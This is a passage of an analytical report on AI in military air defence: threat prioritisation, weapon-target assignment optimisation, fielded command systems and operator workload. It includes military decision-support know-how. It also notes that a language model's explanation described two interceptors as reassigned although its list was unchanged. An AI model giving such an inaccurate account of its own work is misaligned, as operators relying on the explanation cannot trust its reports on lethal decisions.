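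The software must also account for what each threat could destroy. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, lists three common rules. One targets the closest drone first. Another favours drones heading for important places, weighted by distance. The third uses an urgency score based on the distance to impact and the value of the place under threat.

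The formula for such a score can change the order of threats. Suppose a drone is 60 seconds from a fuel store worth 2, and a missile is 180 seconds from a command post worth 10. Dividing value by time ranks the missile first, at 0.056 to 0.033, but dividing value by time squared ranks the drone first. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, describe a common score that adds up distance, relative speed, threat level and importance to the mission, each multiplied by a weight. They call the weights "brittle and scenario-dependent". Somebody has to choose the weights before the attack, which involves judging what is worth protecting.

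### Which battery fires at which threat?

Operations researchers have studied weapon assignment since the 1950s. The usual aim is to minimise the damage to expect from threats that get through:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the damage that threat i would do, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one missile from battery j destroys it. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of missiles that battery j fires at threat i. The product Π is the chance that every missile fired at a threat misses, and the sum Σ adds up the expected damage from all threats. Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number, and a battery cannot fire more missiles than it has ready. Engineers can add other limits, such as how many missiles a launcher can fire at once or how many can be fired at one threat.

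*A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) describes a design that gets the hit chance for each pair of threat and weapon from two libraries, one of threat types and one of weapons. If the software misclassifies a cruise missile as a helicopter, it will look up the wrong hit chance.

Suppose two threats would do damage of 10 and 4, and two batteries have one missile each. Battery A hits the first threat with a chance of 0.9 and the second with 0.8. Battery B's chances are 0.7 and 0.6. If both have to fire, there are four possible plans:

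| Plan | Expected damage | Chance of destroying both threats |
|---|---|---|
| A fires at the first, B at the second | 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 | 54% |
| B fires at the first, A at the second | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8 | 56% |
| Both fire at the first | 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 | 0% |
| Both fire at the second | 10 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 10.3 | 0% |

The first plan is best by expected damage. Firing both missiles at the larger threat would almost certainly destroy it but leave the second untouched, so this is the better choice only if the second threat's value is below about 1.2. If a single hit on the base would be a disaster, the commander may care more about destroying both threats than about expected damage, and by that measure the second plan is slightly better.

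*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds a minimum hit chance for targets that the defence must destroy almost certainly. If the commander requires a 95% chance of hitting the first threat, only the third plan qualifies, because the two missiles together reach 97%, but the expected damage rises from 2.6 to 4.3. Norkin also includes the cost of the missiles, which matters when the attackers are cheap drones.

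The 97% figure holds only if the two missiles succeed or fail independently. If both rely on the same merged track, and that track is wrong one time in ten, the chance of a hit cannot exceed 90%, however many missiles are fired.

### A friendly aircraft among the threats

The formula ignores the chance that a track is friendly. Suppose the first "threat" is a friendly fighter wrongly labelled hostile. The calculation still recommends the first plan, which fires the better battery's missile at the fighter, with a 90% chance of destroying it. The real threat gets only battery B's missile, so the expected damage from it is 1.6, compared with 0.32 if both missiles had been fired at it. A more exact solver would not help, because this plan is already optimal under the formula.

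A planner could add the missing term. Let h be the chance that the track is hostile and F the harm of destroying a friendly aircraft. Firing prevents expected damage of h × V × p and causes expected harm of (1 − h) × F × p. If the missile has no better use, firing is worthwhile only when

h × V > (1 − h) × F

The hit chance p cancels out, so a more accurate missile does not make a doubtful shot more justified. In the base-rate example h is one third, and with V = 10 the condition holds only if F is below 5. A commander who considers the loss of a friendly aircraft and its crew more than half as bad as the damage from the threat should therefore hold fire and look for more evidence. This calculation needs a sound estimate of h, which the label "hostile" alone does not provide.

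### Finding the plan in time

Two batteries and two threats allow four possible plans, which a person can check by hand. Ten of each allow ten billion. Twenty of each allow about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need about three billion years to check them all.

Choosing which battery fires is difficult when a threat may receive more than one missile, because the value of battery B's shot then depends on whether battery A has fired at the same threat. The software therefore cannot score each pairing of battery and threat separately. If each threat gets exactly one missile, the software can add the scores, and the Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, quickly finds the best plan. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) recounts that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known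 method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Some of the cases a battalion meets may still be easy.

Exact solvers avoid checking every plan. They calculate the best result that any plan in a group could give, and discard the group if they already have a better plan. Ahuja and colleagues wrote that earlier exact methods could not solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Theirs solved up to 80 against 80, and got almost optimal answers for 200 against 200 within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that handles 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop, and finds exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

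Norkin uses another method, which works with standard commercial solvers. It takes logarithms to turn the product of miss chances into a sum, and each threat's damage becomes a smooth falling curve. It then approximates the curve with straight lines just below and just above it, which gives two linear problems. The true optimum lies between their answers, so the user knows how far the plan can be from it.

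Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for a single round of fire with known inputs. But a real engagement can have several rounds, so a battery can wait to see whether the first missile misses before firing a second. If each missile has a hit chance of 0.7, this has the same 91% chance of success as firing two together, but uses 1.3 missiles on average instead of 2. The best choice in each round then depends on everything that might happen later, and the number of possibilities grows even faster than it does for a single round.

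### Rules, optimisers and learned policies

A heuristic is a simple rule that usually finds a good plan but doesn't guarantee one. A greedy heuristic picks the most valuable shot first, then the next most valuable. In the example, it sends A at the first threat and B at the second, which is the best plan. If B is badly placed, with a chance of 0.85 against the first threat and only 0.1 against the second, the greedy rule still starts by sending A at the first threat. It then sends B at the first threat too, because B can do little against the second, and the expected damage is 4.15. Sending B at the first threat and A at the second would reduce the expected damage to 2.3.

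Simple rules do better over several rounds. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, model a commander who has a fixed number of shots per round and learns after each round which threats have survived. They prove that spreading fire evenly over the surviving threats is optimal if all threats are equally hard to hit, or if there are two shots per round. If the number of shots grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, spreading fire evenly takes at most a constant number of rounds more than the optimal policy. In numerical experiments, greedy rules that use the hit probabilities came close to the optimum.

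Spreading fire evenly across the threats doesn't require knowing the chance of a hit, which is an advantage against a new drone that nobody has yet fired at. But the model assumes that all threats have the same value, that no new ones arrive during the fight, and that a correct damage report follows each round.

In reinforcement learning, the software plays many simulated attacks, receives a penalty for damage and gradually adjusts its choices to reduce that penalty. Palmas trained software this way for 80 million steps to aim four weapons at 50 drones attacking three zones of different value. Over 500 test attacks, the average damage was 40.7% of the possible maximum, compared with 52.1% under a hand-written rule. The weapons were locked on a target 67% of the time, compared with 53% under the rule.

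The rule was a fairly weak baseline because it ignored where each drone was heading and how far a weapon had to turn to aim at it. It scored each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' value and size. The learned policy received the angle of every weapon and several past positions of each drone, from which it could infer direction. Some of its advantage may come from this better information. Palmas did not test the policy against an optimiser that recalculated the plan at every step, which would be a fairer comparison.

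Autenrieb and Ostermann, at the German Aerospace Center, used a large language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign ten interceptors to ten targets. They gave it distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and asset priorities as text, and it returned each list of pairings in one to two seconds. All ten targets were intercepted, and the Hungarian method, integer programming and an auction algorithm did about as well.

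This is weak evidence that the model can plan. The targets did not manoeuvre, and the published procedure takes its first assignment from the Hungarian method. The model then had instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so in this scenario it could have succeeded by copying. Autenrieb and Ostermann also say the approach is more interpretable. Their sample answer describes two interceptors as reassigned, but the list is identical to the previous one. They present the answer only as an illustration, but it shows why a readable explanation needs to be checked against the plan.

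The evidence best supports using an optimiser for a single round with known inputs, and suggests that simple rules are a good choice for repeated rounds. Learned policies may be useful where turning times, reloading and later arrivals make the problem hard to specify, but so far they have outperformed only fairly weak alternatives.

### What the data and simulators leave out

Every target is hostile in the simulations by Palmas and by Autenrieb and Ostermann, and in the model by Chen and colleagues. Palmas's policy must pick a drone for each weapon at every step, Autenrieb and Ostermann's language model must give every interceptor a target, and Chen and colleagues require the commander to use all available shots in each round. A policy trained under such conditions has no opportunity to learn when to hold fire.

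The attackers are also simpler than real ones. Palmas includes errors in position, size and explosive power, but the drones follow routes fixed in advance and do not react to the defence. It leaves decoys and stealthy drones for future work, and its list of settings includes no ammunition limit. The battle takes place in an area 200 m across, which a drone flying straight would cross in 7 to 20 seconds. This is closer to the last-ditch defence of a building than to a missile battery engaging targets tens of kilometres away.

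For identification, the main problem is a lack of real data. Bhutia and colleagues found no public dataset, so they generated their own. They note that earlier studies of intent each used a different simulated battle, with different measurements and definitions. Nobody can therefore say which method is best. The cases that matter most for friendly fire, such as a damaged aircraft coming home off its route with a dead transponder, are also the rarest, and a generated dataset contains them only if somebody thought to include them.

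If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, its stated confidence applies to a sky in which half the tracks are hostile. The classifier in the base-rate example would then report 98% confidence in a hostile label that is right only a third of the time. Engineers can correct this if they know the real proportion of hostile tracks, but that proportion changes within minutes when an attack begins.

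Grigoraș and Mușat want identification software to draw on classified archives of past air tracks. This would bring in real radar data and real pilots' habits, but it would also make independent checks harder.

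## Which systems are in use, and what does AI do in them?

Makers advertise AI in many of the command systems that armed forces are now buying, but they often don't say what it does. It might recognise a drone in a camera image, predict where a missile will land, recommend which battery should fire, or launch an interceptor. The risks differ because a crew can recheck a doubtful label but often cannot call back an interceptor. The evidence also varies in quality, with independent tests more reliable than press releases. Use in combat suggests that soldiers find a system worth having, but it doesn't show how often the AI is wrong.

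| System | What it connects | Users | What the AI or automation does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCS | Patriot and Sentinel radars, launchers, control posts | United States, Poland | Recommends weapons; can engage automatically under rules that operators set | Independent tests of the network; maker's account of the automation |
| FAAD-C2 with Advanced Battle Manager | Short-range sensors and counter-drone weapons | U.S. Army (planned in 2024) | Recommends a weapon for each target | Maker |
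| Delta | Drones, satellite images, radio intercepts | Ukraine | Detects enemy equipment | Ministry; use in combat |
| Sky Map | Radars, other sensors, video | Ukraine | Detects aerial targets | Press reports; use in combat |
| Nexus | Drones, radars and cameras from different makers | Ukraine; under contract for the Netherlands | Identifies targets | One demonstration; maker's account of use in Ukraine |
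| SkyDefender | Thales radars, SAMP/T NG missiles, other makers' equipment | On offer since March 2026 | Unexplained | Maker |
| SitaWare for drone defence | Sensors and existing counter-drone systems | On order for Denmark | Flags patterns, anomalies and possible threats | Purchase announcement |

### IBCS in Poland

Poland is the first country outside the United States to field IBCS with Patriot at full operational capability. Its 37th Air Defence Missile Squadron fired live missiles with the system at Ustka, on the Baltic coast, in September 2025 (Ames, *Republic of Poland’s NAREW Program Successfully Conducts Live-Fire Test*, 2025). Poland declared full operational capability that December (U.S. Army, *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system*, 2025). The declaration is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because Poland set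 the milestones itself.

More equipment is to join the Polish network. Defence Industry Europe's *Northrop Grumman secures USD 1.4 billion contracts* describes two contracts. The first is a five-year software contract worth $481 million, of which $347.6 million is for Poland. The work includes connecting Polish sensors and the British CAMM missile. The second, worth $899.6 million, provides IBCS as the command system for Poland's two main programmes, Wisła for medium range and Narew for short range.

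The software contract also calls for Northrop Grumman to use AI in "collaborations" that improve software development. This could mean new functions for the crew or tools that help programmers write and test code. Better programming tools would be useful, since IBCS has 5.7 million lines of code in 110 modules (Barone, 2026, *Lighter, more mobile*), but crews would not see them. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* also reports that the company wants to improve the AI in IBCS.

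Barone, who attended a company briefing, reports that in a heavy attack operators could set rules that the system then carries out by itself. John Ferko, head of strategy for the programme's business side, gave the example of putting all theatre ballistic missiles "on automatic" and letting the system choose the weapons. The operators would then be "on top of the loop", overseeing the automation.

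The example Barone gives under the heading of automation and AI is a fixed rule that an engineer can read: if the track is a ballistic missile, engage it. Patriot crews already usually engage ballistic missiles automatically, and IBCS only adds a wider choice of launchers. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile, the system will engage it unless an operator notices and steps in.

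Northrop Grumman also wants to make the control posts smaller and more mobile, because the war in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can destroy fixed ones. A basic IBCS post has two operators, and an attached tent can add ten more. Under the company's plan, the operators could instead work from several light vehicles linked by radio or satellite, and it has bought three for demonstrations. Spreading out should help a crew survive, but operators in separate vehicles cannot lean over to see each other's displays, so they will depend more on the network for a shared understanding.

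Northrop Grumman says more than 20 countries have formally expressed interest in buying IBCS. In September 2026 it also signed memorandums of understanding with Estonian firms about integrating and maintaining the system, but neither these nor the expressions of interest are orders.

### A weapon for every drone

The older Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD-C2) system has linked the Pentagon's counter-drone sensors and weapons since 2020, and the Baltic states use it too. Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army's command system for counter-drone defense* (2024) reports the company's description of an AI addition called the Advanced Battle Manager. It uses the data that FAAD-C2 already receives to analyse threats and recommend the best available weapon for each target.

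The company said it had trained the algorithms on years of live-fire data and tested them at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2024. It said the software avoids friendly fire and can produce a plan in under a quarter of a second. The claimed speed is believable but not very informative, because ordinary optimisers can also plan a single round of fire quickly. A crew would need to know how often the software recommends the wrong weapon or a friendly target, but the company gave Breaking Defense no such figure.

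The training data may not help the software much to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. Records of live firing probably consist mostly of shots at objects that somebody had already decided to shoot down, so the software would learn little from them about when to hold fire, as with the simulations in which every target is hostile.

A company vice president said the new software would let soldiers save lives "with a single click". The system would still fire only with an operator's approval. But if one click approves a plan against twenty drones, the operator accepts twenty identifications at once and may have looked at only a few.

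### Ukraine's several networks

Terzi and Khomovska (2026), in a study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, estimate that Russia launched more than 73,870 Shahed-type attack drones and 8,180 missiles at Ukraine between the invasion of February 2022 and early 2026. That is an average of over 50 drones a day, and they tend to come in waves. Terzi and Khomovska therefore argue that air defences should be judged by throughput, meaning how many targets they can process in a short time without losing control or getting their priorities wrong. This argument is based partly on interviews with serving air defence soldiers, though much of the relevant data is secret.

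Ukraine entered the war with ageing Soviet equipment, and Western systems arrived a few at a time. Its command software was also developed in several parts. Petrov (2023) reports that the national air defence network, Virazh, receives data from Skyfortress, an array of cheap acoustic sensors that detect, track and classify the noisy Shahed drones. Another system, Sky Map, combines radars, thousands of sensors and video, and uses AI to detect aerial targets, according to The Public's *Ukraine is strengthening its air defences using AI and interceptor drones*. Inshorts' *What is Sky Map, Ukraine’s counter-drone system?*, a brief news digest, adds that the U.S. military has deployed it at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. If this is right, a well-equipped foreign force considers Sky Map useful, but the deployment alone is little evidence of how accurate its AI is.

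Delta is the best known of these systems, but its main purpose is to give troops a picture of the whole battlefield. It combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, and commanders at all levels can open it on a laptop or phone. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, announced that an AI platform in Delta could automatically detect enemy equipment (UNN, *Defense Forces to receive DELTA combat digital ecosystem*). This is classification, used to find targets rather than to fire at them.

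Ukrainian officials described the AI as unfinished. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a deputy minister, Yuriy Myronenko, called AI the "biggest goal for next year" and said his ministry had spent 2025 learning to process video quickly and produce targets from it. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's command for new technology, has also developed an AI model for Delta. It described the model as still being integrated for "eventual use" at the front.

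Delta had more than 200,000 users by December 2025, and troops recorded more than 200,000 drone strikes in it in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system* (2026). These figures are strong evidence that soldiers rely on Delta, but hardly any evidence of how useful its AI is. An operator watching the same video might have found many of the targets without help, and the strike count leaves out false detections that somebody had to discard.

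In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to use Delta and adapt it to its own needs. Defence24's *Germany to be first to deploy Ukrainian combat system* (2026) reports that Germany must sign a separate agreement before it gets access, and that Ukraine will not share its army's operational data. German engineers who wanted to retrain any detection model in the system would therefore have to collect their own recordings.

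### Intelic's interceptor test

The Dutch company Intelic makes Nexus, software that lets one operator control drones and sensors from different manufacturers. In late September 2026, Intelic tested Nexus against a mock attack at a disused airbase in the Netherlands. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) has a full account of the test. UA.News' *AI startup integrates various air defense systems into a single network* attributes the story to Reuters but omits the location, so a reader could easily assume the test took place in Ukraine.

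Radars, cameras and other sensors detected the target, and Nexus used their data to identify it as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone then flew up to look at it, and image recognition confirmed that the target was an enemy drone. A person decided to launch the interceptor, which used its own AI to steer towards the target and hit it.

The AI identified the target, a person made the decision, and the AI then guided the interceptor. The second look by the reconnaissance drone is sensible because radar and cameras tend to fail for different reasons, but it takes time. The reconnaissance drone has to get close enough for a usable picture, and a jet-propelled drone flying at 150 m/s covers 9 km in a minute.

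Nexus could have almost any failure rate and still intercept one mock target. The engineers also knew that the target was an "enemy", so the test could not show how often Nexus would mistake a friendly drone or a light aircraft for an enemy. Measuring that error rate would require many flights with harmless objects among the targets.

Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the whole process could run without a person. This is technically plausible, since software could send the launch command as easily as an operator can, but the test did not try it. The company has described its product more modestly elsewhere. At an event in December 2025, Miel van den Brekel of Intelic said that soldiers had to trust the software before the company extended what it could do. IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025), which reports the event, describes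 Nexus as low-level automation with predictable behaviour. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier think-tank study, concluded that real autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the AI was not good enough. It defined autonomy as achieving goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, which is well beyond what an interceptor does when it steers itself into a drone after a person has chosen the target.

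Intelic says that Ukrainian forces have used Nexus since 2025, and Military Times describes the software as a supplement to Delta that is being rolled out there. The Next Web (2026) notes that Intelic is the only source for at least one detail, the software's integration with a Ukrainian company's drones. The best-supported benefit is faster communication. Ukrainian units still sometimes pass on decisions by chat app or telephone, and Anika Kempter, an Intelic engineer, said that replacing these methods saves minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Much of that saving would come from connecting the systems, whether or not any of them uses AI.

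### When "AI" has no stated job

Thales announced SkyDefender on 11 March 2026 as a complete air and missile defence system. According to Airforce Technology (2026), its ForceShield component protects important sites from drones at short range, while SAMP/T NG missiles, with a radar that can detect targets up to 350 km away, cover medium range. Other radars and infrared satellites provide early warning of long-range missiles. The SkyView command system connects all these parts, including equipment from other makers.

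SkyDefender's AI comes through cortAIx, which Thales calls an accelerator, and is supposed to improve operations and counter cyberattacks. That could describe a classifier, a planning tool or a program that detects network intruders. Thales also calls the system "combat-proven". Some of its parts may well have seen combat, but Thales introduced the combined system only that month, and faults in a network often appear only once its parts are connected.

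In 2026 the Danish defence ministry's procurement agency ordered SitaWare, command software for drone defence, from the Danish company Systematic, according to the Danish outlet Krigeren. The software will connect sensors and existing counter-drone systems at several military sites. Its AI will compare and analyse the incoming data to pick out patterns, anomalies and possible threats, and the armed forces will be able to share the resulting picture with the police. Krigeren does not describe any role for the AI in firing.

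In a country at peace, few tracks are hostile, so most of an anomaly detector's alarms will probably be false. Police officers who receive an alert may also know less than an air defence crew about how uncertain it is.

In 2018 the Russian state news outlet Sputnik made a much bolder claim. It reported that a new system would let Russian air defences react in real time, "bypassing the stage of analysis at command posts". The system would combine different weapons, such as the long-range S-400 and the short-range Pantsir, a vehicle with both guns and missiles. Sputnik did not explain how AI would do the analysis, and joint control of different weapons does not require AI. In the 1980s Soviet forces had automated control posts that shared out targets among several kinds of missile unit, and the S-400's command post can direct Pantsir units. The claim is therefore poor evidence that Russia has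 put AI in charge of these weapons.

Akashteer, built by the state-owned company Bharat Electronics, joins the Indian army's radars and air defence weapons into one network. After four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India's government credited it with stopping every incoming projectile. Indian officers had acknowledged limited damage at several air bases, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect record. A count of interceptions also doesn't show how much the software contributed, as opposed to the guns, missiles and jammers.

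Israel's Iron Dome saves interceptors by a well-understood method. Its software predicts where each incoming rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground. Physics almost completely determines an unguided rocket's path, so a good radar track and an equation are enough to predict where it will land. The same method would fail against a drone that can change course.

### Several command systems in one country

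Armed forces buy these systems to replace many separate displays with one, but they are buying several systems, for different weapons and from different companies. Poland will have IBCS for its missiles and another command system for 18 new counter-drone batteries. *Counter-drone batteries to be provided to Poland by Kongsberg and PGZ* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a Polish firm, Advanced Protection Systems, is to supply the second system and connect it to the national air defence network. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland has also bought Maven, AI software from the American company Palantir. Maven supports military decisions in general, so the purchase is not in itself evidence that Polish air defence uses AI.

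The Norwegian company Kongsberg is supplying command software for the Dutch army's Skyranger 30 mobile guns, to put them on the same network as the army's NASAMS and NOMADS missile units. The Dutch defence ministry also has a three-year contract with Intelic worth more than €30 million. According to *Software before drones* (Sawers, 2026), Intelic's Nexus software is meant to connect the ministry's future drones and ground robots, and any drone the ministry buys will have to work with it. Military Times describes the contract more narrowly, as an upgrade to air defence. NATO is also renewing its air command software, and awarded the first three contracts in July 2026 (NCIA, *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*, 2026).

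Connecting any two such networks brings back the problem of matching tracks. It can also lead a crew to mistake one camera image for two pieces of evidence, if software on both networks analyses the same feed and each labels the object "hostile".

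## Does joining the systems reduce the crew's workload?

There are good reasons to expect that joining the systems reduces the crew's workload. A shared network sends a track and its number, so nobody has to match a spoken order to a track on another display. Merged tracks also save the crew from comparing two displays, where they may have to plot the same aircraft twice. Software can also filter out routine traffic, such as an airliner on its filed route, and leave the crew only the tracks that need a decision.

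Evidence from other Army networks is mixed. The Army's Command Post Computing Environment replaces several separate command-post programs with a single interface, and DOT&E judged that it effectively improved situation awareness, as DefenseScoop reports. But DOT&E found that the benefit of another network meant to connect Army units was "diminished due to pervasive task complexity", according to Federal News Network's *DoD oversight office says Army tactical IT systems still too complicated*. Soldiers also found it hard to stay proficient. A network can add more time at the keyboard than it saves in radio calls.

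### How researchers measure workload

The best-known measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the original version they also compare these six items in pairs, choosing which mattered more, and their choices determine each item's weight. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average, called the raw score.

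The questionnaire is easy to administer, but it relies on memory. An operator who has had fifty quiet minutes and ten frantic ones gives a single rating for the hour, though the ten frantic minutes may matter most. People also use the scale differently, so it is better to compare the same operators with and without the software than to compare two groups.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The operator does the main job and also, for example, presses a button whenever a light comes on. Slower reactions to the light suggest that the main job leaves less spare attention. But the extra task can interfere with the main one. It may also draw on a different kind of attention, so an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may still answer spoken questions quickly.

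Researchers can also record physical signs such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, which show changes from moment to moment without interrupting the crew. But pupils also react to the brightness of the display, and heat, fear and coffee also raise the heart rate.

Errors and delays matter most to the people a battery is protecting, but they reveal overload late, because crews can keep up their performance for a while by trying harder. Two crews may shoot down the same targets in the same time even if one is close to its limit, and the difference will show only when something else goes wrong. A good trial therefore combines several measures and includes an unexpected event.

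### What happens when more tracks arrive

A simple queue shows how integration can both reduce and increase the load. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose one operator makes the decisions, one at a time and in order of arrival. If tracks arrive at random and some decisions take much longer than others, the average time to clear a track, including the wait, is

W = s / (1 − λs)

Here s is the average time per decision and λ (lambda) is the number of tracks arriving per second. Their product, λs, is the share of time the operator is busy. As λs approaches one, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the delay rises sharply.

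| Situation | Tracks per minute | Seconds per decision | Operator busy | Average time to clear a track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 2 | 25 | 83% | 150 s |
| Faster decisions | 2 | 15 | 50% | 30 s |
| Faster decisions, 50% more tracks | 3 | 15 | 75% | 60 s |
| Faster decisions, 80% more tracks | 3.6 | 15 | 90% | 150 s |
| Faster decisions, twice as many tracks | 4 | 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

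Cutting ten seconds from each decision reduces the average delay by two minutes, because most of the original 150 seconds was spent waiting. If 80% more tracks arrive, the improvement disappears. With twice as many tracks, the operator never catches up, even with the faster decisions.

Integration can increase or reduce the number of tracks, depending on how well it works. If half of the original two tracks a minute were duplicates and the software merged them correctly, the operator would be busy 42% of the time and would clear a track in about 43 seconds, even if each decision took 25 seconds. Ghost tracks increase the workload. So do additional radars that detect more objects, unless the software can deal with the harmless ones by itself.

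Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the U.S. Air Force's team for connecting its battle management systems, sees the same danger. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), he asks whether the growing flow of data could cause "information overload" and whether machines will have to absorb some of it.

A real crew would keep the queue from growing forever by ignoring some tracks, leaving others to the software or spending less time on each. Spending less time may mean approving the software's recommendations without checking them, so overload can also encourage automation bias.

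### The DASH trials

Ohlund's team tests AI tools with battle managers, the staff who direct an air battle, in a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants work on air operations in general and do not crew missile batteries, but some of their tasks are similar to a battery crew's.

In the first trial, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools. According to ExecutiveGov, they then did a similar one with prototypes that programmers had built during the event. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, according to the Air Force, decisions were seven times faster with the new tools. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the battle managers had already done one scenario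 without the new tools. Having half of them start with the new tools would have separated the two effects.

DASH 2, in July 2025, was closer to air defence. Six company teams and one military team wrote software to pick the best weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports initial results in which the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

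Nobody can read 300 solutions to one problem during a battle. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave smaller figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about 8 seconds to produce ten plans, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared seeker when clouds would block the seeker's view. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

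How much work the software saves therefore depends on how long the checking takes. If an officer needs 90 seconds per plan, checking all ten takes 15 minutes, and the team has saved less than a minute. Checking only the three it ranks highest takes four and a half minutes, but the officer must then trust the software's ranking. An officer who writes a plan also has to look up the weather and the weapon's limits, while one who is handed a finished plan may not think to check for cloud.

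In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel developed courses of action (sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent) for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

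The comparison was not entirely fair to the human planners. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered some of the material when time was short. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This preparation was also human work, but neither the 19 minutes nor the software's time includes it.

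The 97% is also the best tool's score, so it does not show how well a typical one performed. The organisers simulated the weather by hand, although it had caused trouble in DASH 2. Making courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the team's model. If all the steps took equally long, removing this one would shorten the process by about 8%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

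The U.S. Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with machines, collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official account gives no result. A photo caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* mentions researchers analysing workload data again on 22 July 2026. Henley quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying the event had shown that good teaming could "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources", but the article has no figures. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a separate trial called MASH.

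The trials are fairly good evidence that software can produce plans much faster than people, but weak evidence that it lowers workload, because an operator can get a plan in eight seconds and still work as hard as before. Ohlund said after DASH 2 that having so many options would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Commanders who use the software this way will spend the saved time on more attacks.

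A Patriot crew would probably also gain less time than the DASH participants. It has seconds to approve a shot, and ordinary optimisers can already plan a single round of fire in less than a second. Most of the crew's remaining work is deciding whether a track is hostile, which DASH 2 did not test because the targets were already identified.

### What the IBCS tests show about workload

Soldiers have operated IBCS in several large tests, but little about their workload is public. In the 2016 laboratory trials, DOT&E could assess the operators only on basic missions, because the software was unstable and the operators lacked training on the new equipment. The trials therefore could not show how a crew would manage in a complicated attack, but they did show how a bad network creates work through false tracks and frozen workstations.

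The system was more reliable in the 2020 test, which probably saved the crews some of this trouble. But DOT&E's full reports on that test and on the operational test that ended in October 2022 are classified, and its public reports don't include measurements comparing a crew's workload with IBCS to its workload with the old Patriot control post.

The manufacturer's claims are about decisions rather than workload. Christine Harbison, a vice president of Northrop Grumman, said the operational test had shown "more informed and faster decisions", according to ASDNews' *NGC's IBCS Ready for Fielding, Connecting the Battlespace* (2022). The Army ran that test independently, and another company representative told DefenseScoop that Northrop Grumman did not have access to all the data the evaluators were reviewing. Even if Harbison is right, the crews' workload may not have fallen, because they could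 have decided faster by working harder.

A direct test would not be difficult to design. The same crews could fight the same simulated attacks at both kinds of control post, with half the crews starting at the old one. Researchers would compare NASA-TLX ratings, reactions to a secondary task, and errors, first with everything working and then after a relay or a radar fails.

### A language model and four analysts

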